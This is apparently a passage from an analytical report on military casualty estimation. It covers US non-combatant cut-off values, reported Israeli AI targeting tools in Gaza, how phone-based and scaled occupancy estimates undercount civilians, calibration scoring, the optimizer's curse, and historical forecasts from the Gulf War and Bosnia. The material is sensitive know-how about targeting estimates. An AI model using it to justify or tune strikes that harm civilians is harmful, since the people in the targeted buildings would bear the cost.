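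The limit was 30 expected civilian deaths for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and by 2011 such limits had become known as non-combatant cut-off values. The value was zero for most targets during much of Barack Obama's presidency, until the government relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. The value varied with the target's importance. Gersten said that Osama bin Laden would have had a value of 30, while a low-level commander typically had a value of zero.

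A strike that exceeded the value could still go ahead. During the campaign against Islamic State, Gersten would ask for a value of 14 or 15 when an operation needed it. He recalled that Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, told him to use his own judgment "100 times out of 100". This is one officer's recollection, and the figure is probably not an exact count. But if it is roughly right, the cut-off made officers consult a superior without changing many decisions.

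The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it stopped using the values in 2018 because they were neither effective nor useful, and that the newer edition of the manual had removed them. When the article appeared, the Pentagon was still considering a new policy on civilian harm, and it was unclear whether the policy would restore the values or use a non-numerical alternative.

People who work on civilian harm disagreed about the loss. Chris Woods, who directed the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower values led to fewer civilian deaths. That is plausible, although operations with low values may also differ in their targets and their distance from cities. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that having a number forces planners to discuss what harm is acceptable. David Deptula, a retired general, objected specifically to the value of zero, which he argued prolonged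 the war against Islamic State and gave the group more time to commit atrocities.

Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst, argued that a cut-off is of little use if nobody can trust the estimate compared with it. This is a good reason to distrust a strike that barely passes. But a commander who weighs the same estimate without a cut-off has the same problem, so removing the cut-off did not solve it.

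Garlasco also described how the population figures could be wrong. When he worked on targeting for Iraq in 2003, his team used historical census figures. He believed that these were very old and that they biased the models. He later worked with an American university on tools that would combine data from many mobile phones to show when people were in an area.

### Estimating who remained in Gaza

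The Israeli army has used phones in a similar way. Human Rights Watch (2024) described four digital tools that the army used in Gaza, one of which tracked mobile phones to monitor the evacuation of parts of the north. The other three helped the army choose or find targets. The Gospel lists buildings to attack, Lavender rates people by their suspected links to armed groups, and Where's Daddy? is meant to determine when a target is at a particular location.

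Much of the public information about the casualty estimates comes from unnamed sources. Two said in the NZ Herald that software estimated the number of civilians in an area by applying image recognition to drone footage and counting phones connected to cell towers. A former senior military source told the Guardian in December 2023 that the army had a "very accurate" measure of how many civilians were leaving a building before a strike, shown as a green, yellow or red signal. A lawyer who advises governments on military AI told the Guardian that little empirical evidence supported such accuracy. Like other probability labels, the colours do not specify how many people each one represents.

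Phone signals indirectly measure how many people are present. Suppose a district has 100 residents with 50 phones, and 25 phones remain in contact after an evacuation order. Software might infer that half the residents have left. But if ten of the missing phones belong to people who stayed and have flat batteries or no working tower nearby, 35 phones are still there, and 70% of residents probably are too. A house for ten people then holds seven on average, rather than five. Human Rights Watch argued in *Gaza*, a press release about the same tools, that phone-location data is too inaccurate for military decisions, particularly after the massive damage to Gaza's communications network. That damage would make the software overestimate how many people had left, and so underestimate how many a strike could harm.

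Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, also reported that automated software miscalculated the number of non-combatants in each household, according to the copy in the AI Incident Database. The software reportedly started from the number of people who had lived in a building before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents thought to have left.

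Scaling prewar occupancy by the share of residents who remain can give the right total for a district but the wrong number for each house. If a district had ten houses with ten residents each and half the people have left, scaling gives five people per house and a correct total of 50. But families tend to leave together, so five houses may be full and five empty. Or the 50 who stayed may have gathered in the two strongest houses.

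| Where the remaining 50 people are | Estimate for each house | People in each occupied house | Empty houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| In five full houses | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Gathered in two houses | 5 | 25 | 8 |

The average is correct in all three rows, so if the army attacked houses at random, the errors in its estimates would cancel out over many strikes. But every house gets the same estimate, so the estimates have no resolution and can't help an officer tell an empty house from a full one.

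The errors stop cancelling out if the army waits until a target is at home. When five houses are full and five are empty, it then strikes only full ones. Each holds ten people, including the target, but the estimate is still five. Where's Daddy? is meant to find targets this way, often at their presumed family homes according to media reports, so combining it with scaled estimates would make the forecasts systematically too low. This is an inference from how the tools reportedly work, and the size of the error in real strikes would depend on how often officers checked a house by other means, such as a drone watching the door, which could correct the estimate.

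An underestimate matters most near the limit on civilian deaths. Abraham reported that the army allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The NZ Herald gave a figure of about 15 from the Israeli organisation Breaking the Silence, which cited soldiers' testimony. The newspaper also quoted Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, who said that the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level target. With a limit of 15, a strike estimated to kill five civilians would meet the limit even if 25 people were in the house.

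The army disputes much of this account. In a statement to the Guardian, quoted by Fortune (2024), it denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said it doesn't attack when the expected collateral damage is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Fortune could not verify the accounts of Abraham's unnamed sources. The army's statement about excessive damage describes how it uses estimates, so it could be true even if the estimates were far too low.

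The army also says the Gospel reduces civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), while critics call the system unproven. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, concluded that the army's use of AI had been more about speed than accuracy. Scaling fits that description, because software can apply one percentage to thousands of buildings much faster than anyone can check who is inside.

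### Errors outside the formula

Even an accurate count of residents would leave out some of the people at risk. The American method generally ignores people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and passengers in passing cars. It also assumes that weapons work as designed, so its estimates don't cover guidance failures. The radii are based on rolling ground and soft soil, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that weapon effects can reach significantly further on flat, open terrain.

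The manual exempts tank guns, machine guns and many aircraft guns and rockets from the formal estimate, because the danger from them comes mainly from where the rounds land rather than the size of the explosion. The law of war still requires commanders to consider civilians. When time is short, aircrew or soldiers directing a strike can make a simplified estimate, usually by voice, which the manual calls a degraded mode.

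The method also leaves out secondary explosions, which happen when a weapon sets off ammunition, fuel or other explosives at the target. On 17 March 2017, an American aircraft dropped a bomb of about 500 pounds on two snipers on the second floor of a building in Mosul, Iraq. According to the Pentagon's account in Defense Daily, the bomb killed the snipers and set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died.

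Bad weather had kept drones from filming the building for two days, and the general who approved the strike didn't know the civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would not have approved it had he known. A better count would have revealed the civilians, but an analyst who applied the formula perfectly would still have left out the planted explosives.

The most serious gap may be misidentification. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs of Staff report that most collateral damage incidents result from attacking the wrong target. The calculation can't catch this mistake, because it starts after someone else has identified the target. The level 5 worksheet counts civilians in nearby buildings and in dual-use targets, but it has no entry for people inside a target believed to be purely military. If that target is really a home, the estimate leaves out everyone inside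 it, who are the people in greatest danger.

A planner could allow for this by adding the risk of a mistake to the estimate. The night estimate for the weapons store was 6.75 casualties before rounding. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the store is really a residential building with 80 people inside, all of whom would be killed or wounded. This adds 0.05 × 80 = 4 expected casualties and brings the total to 10.75, above the cut-off of ten.

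## What would show that a casualty estimate is calibrated?

A planner who allows for a 5% risk of hitting the wrong building needs to know whether that mistake happens in 5% of strikes. Every loss forecast needs the same check, whether it comes from an attrition model, a simulation or a table. To do this, someone has to store each forecast before the operation, record what happened, and compare the two over many operations.

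### Scoring a probability

The usual score for forecasts of a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each mission, let p be the forecast probability of casualties, and let y be 1 if there were casualties and 0 if not. The Brier score is the average of (y − p)² over all missions, so lower is better and a perfect forecaster scores zero. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if everyone comes back unharmed and 0.81 if someone doesn't.

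Forecasters get their best expected Brier score only by reporting the probability they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call scores with this property strictly proper. If the real risk is 10%, a forecast of 10% scores 0.09 on average and a forecast of zero scores 0.10, where lower is better. A developer who counted correct yes-or-no answers instead would favour a program that never predicts casualties, because it would be right 90% of the time.

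In 1973 Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives in a simpler way:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, group together the missions that received the same forecast. Let P be a group's forecast, let f be the fraction of the group that ended with casualties, and let m be that fraction for all missions together. Then, weighting each group by its number of missions:

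Reliability = average of (f − P)²

Resolution = average of (f − m)²

Uncertainty = m(1 − m)

The name "reliability" is confusing, because a large value means poor calibration. Uncertainty depends only on the missions, so no forecaster can change it.

Suppose a force carries out 100 missions, of which 40 are night landings and 60 are daytime advances by road. Casualties occur in 2 of the landings and 18 of the advances, or 20 missions in all. Three systems each forecast the probability of casualties for every mission.

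| System | Forecast for night / day | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% / 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Well informed | 5% / 30% | 0 | 0.015 | 0.160 | 0.145 |
| Overconfident | 1% / 10% | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.160 | 0.170 |

The base-rate system is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between plans. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) built a similar benchmark for a contest in forecasting deaths from armed conflict, described in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*. It draws past death counts at random from any country over the previous 20 years, so every country gets nearly the same forecast. They expected it to be well calibrated globally but to perform very poorly for any single country.

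The overconfident system has the worst score of the three, but it ranks the plans correctly, so a commander who has to carry out one of the two plans would do better with it than with the base rate. However, it estimates a 30% risk at 10%, which might badly mislead a commander deciding whether to attack at all.

The system whose forecasts are too low is also easier to correct than the base-rate system. Once there is a record of outcomes, a developer can replace each forecast with the observed frequency, changing 1% to 5% and 10% to 30%. The system then matches the well-informed one. The same correction doesn't help the base-rate system, because it gives every plan the same forecast.

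Siegert adds that the overall average is often a poor baseline, and that forecasters should compare a system with the best simple forecast they could use without it. When he compared predictions of European summer temperatures with a forecast based on the previous summer instead of the long-run average, their measured resolution fell by almost half. For a military planner, the simple forecast might be last month's loss rate in the same sector. A system that beats only the average for the whole war may not improve on that rate.

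### Scoring a number of casualties

When a system forecasts a count, the Brier score is too crude, because it treats one casualty and fifty as the same event. Hegre and colleagues chose the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) as the main measure for their contest. It compares the whole forecast distribution with the number that occurred:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of x casualties or fewer. H(x) is 0 when x is below the actual number and 1 otherwise. For whole numbers of casualties, the integral is a sum over x = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

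Suppose a system gives a plan a 70% chance of no casualties, a 20% chance of one and a 10% chance of two. F is then 0.7 at zero casualties, 0.9 at one and 1 at two. If there are no casualties, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.9 − 1)² = 0.10. If there are two, the score is 0.7² + 0.9² = 1.30. If the forecast probabilities are right, the average score over many missions is 0.30. A system that always predicted no casualties would average 0.40 on the same missions.

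The CRPS is measured in the same units as the forecast, here casualties, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the size of the error. A staff officer's "about 12" can therefore be compared with a simulator's full distribution on the same scale. The score also gives credit for near misses. If 12 soldiers become casualties, a forecast concentrated on 10 scores better than one concentrated on 40.

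Because most operations cause no casualties, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) differs little between a system that warns of rare casualties and one that never does. If 990 of 1,000 patrols end safely and the other ten lead to five casualties each, a system that always predicts zero has an average CRPS of 0.0500. One that correctly gives every patrol a 1% chance of five casualties scores 0.0495, which is only 1% better.

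In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) forecast deaths in squares of land about 55 km across in Africa and the Middle East. In the average month, fewer than 0.4% of the squares had any recorded deaths. Their models beat the benchmarks by tiny absolute margins, but using simulated data, the researchers found that margins this small probably reflected sizable differences in forecast quality. When they ranked the models within each country, theirs did better where violence occurred and worse where there was none, because their models never put the chance of violence at exactly zero. A military tester could likewise score dangerous missions separately, provided the tester picks them by what was known beforehand, since picking them because they ended badly would reward a system that always predicts disaster.

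### How many missions a test needs

Suppose a system puts the chance of casualties at 5% for each mission of a certain type, and the real risk is 10%. Over 150 missions, a 5% risk leads to casualties in 7 or 8 missions on average, and a 10% risk in 15. But either risk could lead to casualties in 11 missions by chance, so that result would not show whether the estimate was right.

A tester has to choose how often to be wrong. A common choice is to accept a 5% chance of accusing an honest system and to require an 80% chance of catching the error. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The number of missions is then approximately:

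n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 150

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. An exact calculation, which counts missions in whole numbers, gives a figure closer to 170.

Larger errors take fewer missions to detect. If the real risk were 30%, 14 missions would be enough. Errors in small risks take many more, and distinguishing a true risk of 2% from a claimed 1% takes around 800 missions.

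Thirty missions in a row without casualties are still consistent with a risk near 10% per mission, twice what the system claimed. If the risk per mission is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^30, which is 5% when p is about 9.5%. Ruling out a risk above 5% at the same standard takes 59 missions without casualties, and ruling out one above 1% takes about 300.

These figures assume that the missions are independent and received the same forecast. A system with five probability labels needs a separate record for each label. The same surprises can affect all the missions against one enemy unit in one month, so 150 of them may provide much less information than 150 from different campaigns. Hegre and colleagues worried that even a year of worldwide conflict would give them limited data and that scores would vary considerably over time, so they also asked contestants for forecasts of the six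 years before it.

Small samples also distort the three parts of the Brier score. If a perfectly calibrated system gives each of ten missions a 20% chance of casualties, often more or fewer than two will have them. The average squared gap between forecast and frequency is 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 10 = 0.016, which is larger than the entire benefit from resolution in the table above. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* confirms that the standard calculation makes forecasters look worse calibrated than they are. Its proposed correction reduces the bias, but no method can remove it entirely.

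An air force that carries out thousands of strikes could test its estimates of civilian casualties if it investigated enough of the sites. No army fights 150 comparable brigade attacks, so anyone testing estimates for those would have to pool different kinds of operation and accept a vaguer answer.

### Why the record of missions misleads

Even a long record covers only the plans that commanders carried out. If software drafts ten plans and the commander chooses one, the other nine forecasts can't be checked against an outcome. Commanders tend to reject plans with high casualty estimates, so the record will contain few outcomes for testing whether those estimates are accurate.

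The choice can also distort the forecasts that do get tested. Suppose a system gives 100 plans a 20% chance of casualties. Half of them carry a 10% risk and half 30%, and commanders can tell which is which from local knowledge that the software lacks. They carry out only the safer half, and 10% of those missions end with casualties. A tester would conclude that the system overestimates risk and might lower its 20% to 10%. A commander new to the area would then see 10% beside plans that carry a 30% risk.

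A commander who considers two plans equally good could choose between them at random, as doctors assign treatments in a clinical trial. The commander's private knowledge then wouldn't affect which plan's casualty estimate is tested. But this only works for plans that seem about equally good, because no commander could defend sending soldiers on a plan that looked clearly worse in order to test the software.

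Commanders also change plans because of the estimates. Suppose a system gives each of 100 missions a 30% chance of casualties. In 80 cases the commander responds by adding air cover, which lowers the risk to 10%. The other 20 go ahead unchanged. On average, 8 of the first group and 6 of the second end with casualties, so the observed rate is 14%. The system looks badly wrong, although every forecast was correct for the plan it described. A low estimate can also become too low if the commander responds to it by sending the escort elsewhere.

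Testers should save each version of the plan with its own forecast, and score only the last forecast made before the operation for the plan that the force carried out. This doesn't account for decisions made once fighting starts. If a commander turns back at the first sign of trouble, the mission ends with few casualties, and the tester has to know whether the forecast allowed for turning back.

### Which missions count as comparable

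To check calibration, a tester has to choose which missions to group together. The base rate given earlier for the bridge was 12 of 60 seizures, or 20%. If the new plan is a night attack on a prepared defender, the same 60 cases can give four different base rates, depending on whether the tester counts all of them, only the night attacks, only the attacks on prepared defenders, or only the night attacks on prepared defenders.

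| Comparison class | Seizures with casualties | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| All seizures | 12 of 60 | 20% |
| At night | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| Against a prepared defender | 8 of 16 | 50% |
| At night against a prepared defender | 1 of 3 | 33% |

All four rates are correct. The last class resembles the plan most closely, but with only three cases, its rate of one in three is compatible with a true risk anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such classes the reference-class problem. More data allow narrower classes, but every mission is unique in some respect, so the analyst still has to choose one.

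The benchmarks that Hegre and colleagues used differ in the same way. One forecasts each country from its own previous 12 months, and another draws on the whole world over 20 years. The first gives a country that has been at peace for a year no chance of any deaths, while the second gives it a roughly 13% chance, because about 87% of all monthly country records show no deaths. A well-chosen reference class can be hard to beat. As of February 2025, a benchmark built from recent conflict history was ahead of every contestant, according to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that launched the contest.

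A casualty estimate needs a class of comparable missions whether or not a single mission can have a probability, which is an old dispute, and neither side's definition of probability determines which missions belong in that class. Richard von Mises, a mathematician, defined probability as the frequency in a long series of similar events and thought it made no sense to speak of one for a single case. On his view, the planner needs the class to give the number a meaning. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, treated probability as a person's degree of belief, which a planner can have about any mission, but a tester still needs the class to check it.

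Two well-calibrated systems can give the same plan different probabilities because they have different information. A system whose only information is that the attack is at night may correctly assign 10%, while another that also has information about the defender assigns 33%. Calibration can't be used to choose between them, but over many missions the better-informed system will have higher resolution.

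### Simulated outcomes and missing records

A casualty forecast taken from a simulator will look well calibrated against further runs of that simulator, however wrong it is about real battles, because every run uses the same assumptions. Developers may be tempted to test forecasts this way because real missions are scarce.

Simulated battles can reveal that a program misreports its own results, or that a language model wrote "5%" when the simulation it was summarising gave a different figure. To test the simulator itself, a developer has to give it what a military staff knew before a real operation and compare its forecast with the actual losses. The developer must not have used that operation to adjust the simulator, because a match would then be weak evidence that it can forecast other operations.

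Records of real outcomes also contain errors. Mittermaier and colleagues review research on conflict databases, which rely mostly on news reports. The death counts are reasonably accurate for events that reporters cover, but it is often hard to know how much violence goes unreported. An unreported strike that killed civilians may look the same in the data as one that harmed nobody, and a system that underestimates civilian harm would then appear well calibrated.

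### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

When software compares many plans, its lowest casualty estimate is likely to be too low, even if its estimates are right on average. Every estimate contains some error, and a plan can rank lowest partly because the software underestimated its losses, though it is still likely to be a good plan.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof, adapted here to losses. The chosen plan is the one with the lowest estimated losses, and the best plan is the one with the lowest true losses. The chosen plan's true losses are at least as high as the best plan's, and its estimate is at least as low. So true losses minus the estimate is at least as large for the chosen plan as for the best plan. If the estimates are right on average, this difference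 averages zero for the best plan, so it averages zero or more for the chosen plan. The chosen plan's true losses therefore tend to exceed its estimate.

The size of the effect depends on how much the plans' true losses differ and how large the estimation errors are. Suppose the true losses are normally distributed around 20 casualties with a standard deviation of 3, and the errors are independent of them and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 4. The estimates then vary around 20 with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5.

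The lowest of three draws from a normal curve is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean. For ten draws it is 1.54 below, and for 1,000 it is 3.24. If predicted losses have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, the lowest predicted loss among 1,000 plans is therefore on average about 20 − 3.24 × 5 = 3.8.

Only part of that advantage is real. True differences between plans account for 36% of the variance in the estimates (3²/5²), so on average 36% of an estimate's distance from 20 reflects the plan and the rest is error. The expected losses are therefore 20 − 0.36 × 16.2 = 14.2.

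| Plans compared | Predicted losses of the best-looking plan | Losses to expect | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 15.8 | 18.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 17.2 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 14.2 | 10.4 |

Choosing the plan with the lowest casualty estimate tends to select an estimate that is too low. This bias is modest when a staff drafts three plans by hand, but could be severe with software like that of Schubert and colleagues, which generates thousands. The commander is still better off with the larger search, because a plan that would average 14 casualties is better than one that would average 18.5. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues that the choice may be perfectly good even though it is a mistake to believe the number attached to it.

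The example also shows why "right on average" is a weaker claim than "calibrated". The errors cancel out over all 1,000 plans, so a developer who checked only the average error would find nothing wrong. But if the commander carried out every plan with an estimate of 10, the average loss would be 16.4.

The optimizer's curse weakens when the plans' true values are far apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When the gap between neighbouring options equals one standard deviation of the error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations. When the gap is three times as wide, it falls to 0.07. Smith and Winkler had originally published 0.22 for the first case because of a mistake in their simulation.

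The curse is also weaker when all the plans share the same error, such as a wrong assumption about enemy strength, because the error doesn't favour one plan over another. The shared error can still make every forecast too low.

### Correcting the winning estimate

One remedy is to pull each estimate back towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. For the plans above:

Corrected estimate = 20 + 0.36 × (original estimate − 20)

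The 0.36 is the variance of the true losses divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. The adjustment barely moves accurate estimates but moves noisy ones most of the way to the average. Here it changes the 3.8 to 14.2.

Shrinkage changes the estimates, but it can change their ranking only if some are noisier than others. Suppose one plan has an estimate of 12 with an error of 4, and another has an estimate of 14 with an error of 1 because the staff have carried it out many times. The corrected estimates are 17.1 and 14.6, so the familiar plan becomes the better choice.

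It is hard to know how far to shrink the estimates. Their standard deviation is 5, but the software has no way to determine how much of that variation is error. If the true losses had a standard deviation of 4 and the errors 3, the 1,000 estimates would look the same, but the correct factor would be 0.64, and the expected losses under the best-looking plan would be 9.6 instead of 14.2. The planner can distinguish these cases only with outside evidence, such as the results of past missions, and must then decide which past missions are comparable.

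Ben-Haim asks where the planner is supposed to get the probabilities that Smith and Winkler's remedy, a general form of shrinkage, requires. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, who work on online experiments at Meta, also warn that such corrections are sensitive to the starting assumptions, and arguably more so when the result was selected as the winner. A search through thousands of plans makes the problem worse, because it tends to find whatever the simulator gets most wrong. If a software bug makes one kind of attack look almost free of casualties, the winning plan's estimate may contain an error far larger than a normal curve allows, and the formula will shrink the estimate too little.

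The other remedy is to estimate the chosen plan's losses again, using evidence that played no part in choosing it. In the example, the second estimate would average 14.2, and getting it doesn't require knowing how much of the original 5 comes from real differences and how much from error. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared several corrections in simulated business experiments, including one that chooses with part of the data and estimates with the rest. That correction worked best when the options were similar. When they differed greatly, the uncorrected estimate did better, and no method was best in every case. They also warn that corrections for bias usually make an estimate less precise. A single second estimate with an error of 4 could easily be 10 or 18.

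The second estimate also has to be independent of the first one's errors. Running the same simulator again with new random numbers reduces only the error due to chance. If the simulator underestimates the danger of river crossings, it will do so again. A different model, or a group of officers who haven't seen the first figure, would be a better check, though they may rely on the same faulty intelligence.

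Selection bias can also return if a staff re-estimates the ten best-looking plans and reports the lowest of the new figures. That figure is again the lowest of ten, so in the example it would be about five casualties too low. The staff would need a third estimate of the final plan, made after they had chosen it.

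## How accurate have casualty forecasts been?

Armed forces rarely publish their loss forecasts alongside the results, so outsiders can't measure the forecasts' accuracy over hundreds of operations. The patchy public evidence includes a few well-documented wars, field investigations of airstrikes, a research contest in forecasting conflict deaths, and a large survey of how well officials judge probabilities.

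### American losses in the 1991 Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Before a US-led coalition drove its army out early the next year, officials and scholars forecast how many Americans the war would kill or wound. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collects most of the forecasts below. Trevor Dupuy made one of them using his own combat model, so the institute named after him is not a neutral judge. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Anderson 2020), a study from the US Army's staff college, gives Dupuy's figure as 3,337 casualties.

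| Forecaster | Date | US losses forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Security Council, according to the press | September 1990 | 20,000 to 30,000 killed and wounded | Reportedly Pentagon computer models |
| Barry Posen, political scientist | November 1990 | 4,000 to 10,000 casualties | Loss rates from wars in 1944, 1967 and 1973 |
| Trevor Dupuy | Late 1990 | 3,337 casualties | Combat model based on past battles |
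| Joshua Epstein, military analyst | December 1990 | 3,000 to 16,000 casualties | Combat model |
| US Central Command medical staff | December 1990 | 20,000 casualties, including 7,000 killed | Reported briefing |
| John Mearsheimer, political scientist | January 1991 | Fewer than 1,000 killed | Judgment of the two armies' quality |
| US Army planners | February 1991 | 20,000 casualties in the first five days | Army planning estimate |

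The ground war lasted about 100 hours. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) gives the official count for the whole war as 148 Americans killed in action and 467 wounded. Anderson counts 102 and 417, and the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported 147 and 357. Total combat casualties were between about 500 and 615, depending on the source. Dupuy's forecast was five to seven times too high, and the Army's was more than 30 times too high.

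Dupuy's method allowed for an error of 50% either way. For a forecast of 3,337, that gives a range of about 1,670 to 5,000. The actual total was well below that range, and the institute acknowledges that losses fell below even the lowest of his ranges.

His forecast of the war's length was much closer. He predicted 30 to 42 days, and the war lasted 43. The close match depended on two errors that offset each other. The bombing lasted longer than he expected, and the ground war was much shorter than the 10 to 14 days he predicted.

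Mearsheimer correctly forecast "fewer than 1,000 killed", but this was an easier task because he would have been right whether 10 or 900 Americans died. Still, he judged the gap in quality between the two armies better than the modellers did, and he used no combat model. His success weakens Anderson's conclusion that Army planners should have used a quantitative method like Dupuy's. Dupuy did far better than the Army, but the Army's forecast also used calculations, and Mearsheimer, a political scientist, did well without any.

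Some of the forecasts assumed a different campaign from the one the coalition fought. The earliest official figures, from September, probably assumed a frontal attack by one Army corps and a Marine force. The government instead approved a flanking attack by two Army corps and more Marines, partly because it feared heavy casualties. The September forecast may therefore have helped to prevent the losses it predicted, and it can't fairly count as a miss. The same can't be said of the official forecasts of December and February, which still predicted 20,000 casualties after the plan had changed. A Los Angeles Times (1991) article from March also lists a forecast of at least 10,000 deaths in a 12-week drive to Baghdad, which the coalition never attempted.

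The forecasters also shared some assumptions. Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* notes that scholars largely used Cold War models and databases designed for a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Those models assume that the enemy will fight. Epstein explained afterwards that "the Iraqis didn't resist", which may be true, but a commander needs a forecast that allows for that possibility.

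Averaging forecasts doesn't remove an error that comes from an assumption the forecasters share. A planning program that queries five language models could get five similar casualty figures that are all wrong for the same reason.

Anderson argues that forecasting too many casualties also put the mission at greater risk, because it led the Army to give medical support priority over combat power.

### Bosnia and the problem of chosen examples

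In 1995 the Dupuy Institute forecast American deaths in a peacekeeping mission to Bosnia. According to an account on History News Network, nobody had assembled loss records for such missions, so the researchers built a database from 90 wars, contingencies and peacekeeping operations. They estimated a 50% chance of fewer than 17 American deaths in the first year (12 in combat and five from other causes) and a 90% chance of fewer than 25. There were six American casualties from all causes that year and no combat deaths.

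This forecast was better than those for the Gulf War. Its estimate, in the tens rather than the thousands, was the right order of magnitude. According to The Dupuy Institute, General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, took it into the meeting where President Clinton decided to send troops.

The forecast was probably still too high. The two published probabilities set only upper limits on deaths, so any low total fits them. If the forecast was roughly symmetrical around 17, it also implied a 90% chance of more than nine deaths, but the actual total was six. That is also below the likely range of 11 to 29 deaths that the Dupuy Institute gave for one scenario. But the researchers had warned that a transport plane might crash. One crash could have killed more than 25 people, and the same forecast would then have looked far too optimistic. A single mission isn't enough to show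 whether the forecast was too high or too low.

The Dupuy Institute's *I like to claim that we are three-for-three in our predictions…* (2021) counts its forecasts for the Gulf War, Bosnia and, later, Iraq as successes. It claims that each was either the closest public estimate or "pretty much dead on". Calling the Gulf War forecast a success is generous, because it was at least five times too high.

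Even three real successes would be weak evidence if the forecaster chose which forecasts to advertise. Suppose eight firms each have an even chance of coming close to the actual casualty count in any one war. After three wars, on average one of them would have a perfect record by luck alone.

Famous failures are a selected sample, because a forecast of 20,000 casualties that ends in about 600 is more likely to be retold than one that was roughly right. Brookings' *Counting Casualties* calls such predictions "notoriously inaccurate" and gives the 1991 war as its example. These cases can't establish how often casualty forecasts fail, or whether they tend to be too high or too low. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, senior American officials were far too optimistic in assuming that their army could easily stabilise the country (Friedman 2025, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*).

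### Testing Dupuy's model on past battles

A match across many past battles is better evidence for a model than one successful forecast because it is less affected by selection, provided the tester didn't pick the battles to suit the model. The strength of that evidence also depends on where the model's combat effectiveness values come from. The historian Christopher Lawrence discusses validating Dupuy's approach in *War by Numbers* (2017).

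Suppose a historian finds that the larger side lost 322 soldiers in the earlier battle of 1,000 against 600. Lanchester's square law gives that number if each soldier on the smaller side was one and a half times as effective as each soldier on the larger side. But some value for effectiveness would match almost any losses, so the model is bound to fit if the historian works out that value from the same battle.

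A proper test takes an army's effectiveness value from earlier battles and applies it to a new one, as Dupuy had to do in 1990. He had ranked the Iraqi army of 1973 behind the Israeli, Jordanian, Egyptian and Syrian armies, and estimated that the Israelis were 3.43 times as effective as the Iraqis. He then assumed that the Iraqis had improved during their 1980–1988 war with Iran. The Dupuy Institute acknowledges that this assumption was wrong and helped make his casualty forecast too high.

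After the war, Dupuy's firm published a new estimate. According to HERO-TNDA, it was 17% above the actual casualties, although its figure for those killed in action was 20% too low. Both errors were well within the method's 50% margin. This suggests that the equations could produce a reasonable answer with suitable inputs, but it doesn't show that anyone could have chosen those inputs beforehand, as a planner must.

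*Ground Forces Battle Casualty Rate Patterns* found that the casualty methods and simulations of its time failed to reproduce important patterns in real loss rates. Better intelligence about the enemy won't be enough to correct a model that misses those patterns.

An AI planning program that uses an attrition model has the same weakness, and a language model may make it harder to notice by filling in a plausible effectiveness value without any evidence. Such a program is also harder to test on famous wars than Dupuy's equations are, because the language model's training data very likely includes the outcomes of wars such as the Gulf War.

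### Civilian deaths found on the ground

Testing forecasts of civilian casualties means comparing the estimate made before each strike with a careful count made afterwards. The best-known field investigation provides only the counts. For *The Uncounted*, published in the New York Times Magazine in 2017, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq. They found that one in five of the strikes they could attribute to the US-led coalition against Islamic State had killed civilians.

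The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157. The rate on the ground was about 31 times as high.

The two counts measure different things. The coalition usually began with an allegation, tried to match it to a strike in its records, and acknowledged deaths only if it found the allegation credible. Its count might miss people whose families never reported their deaths or couldn't give a precise location. Aerial video also can't show who is under a collapsed roof. Khan and Gopal began with the damage and asked residents who had died.

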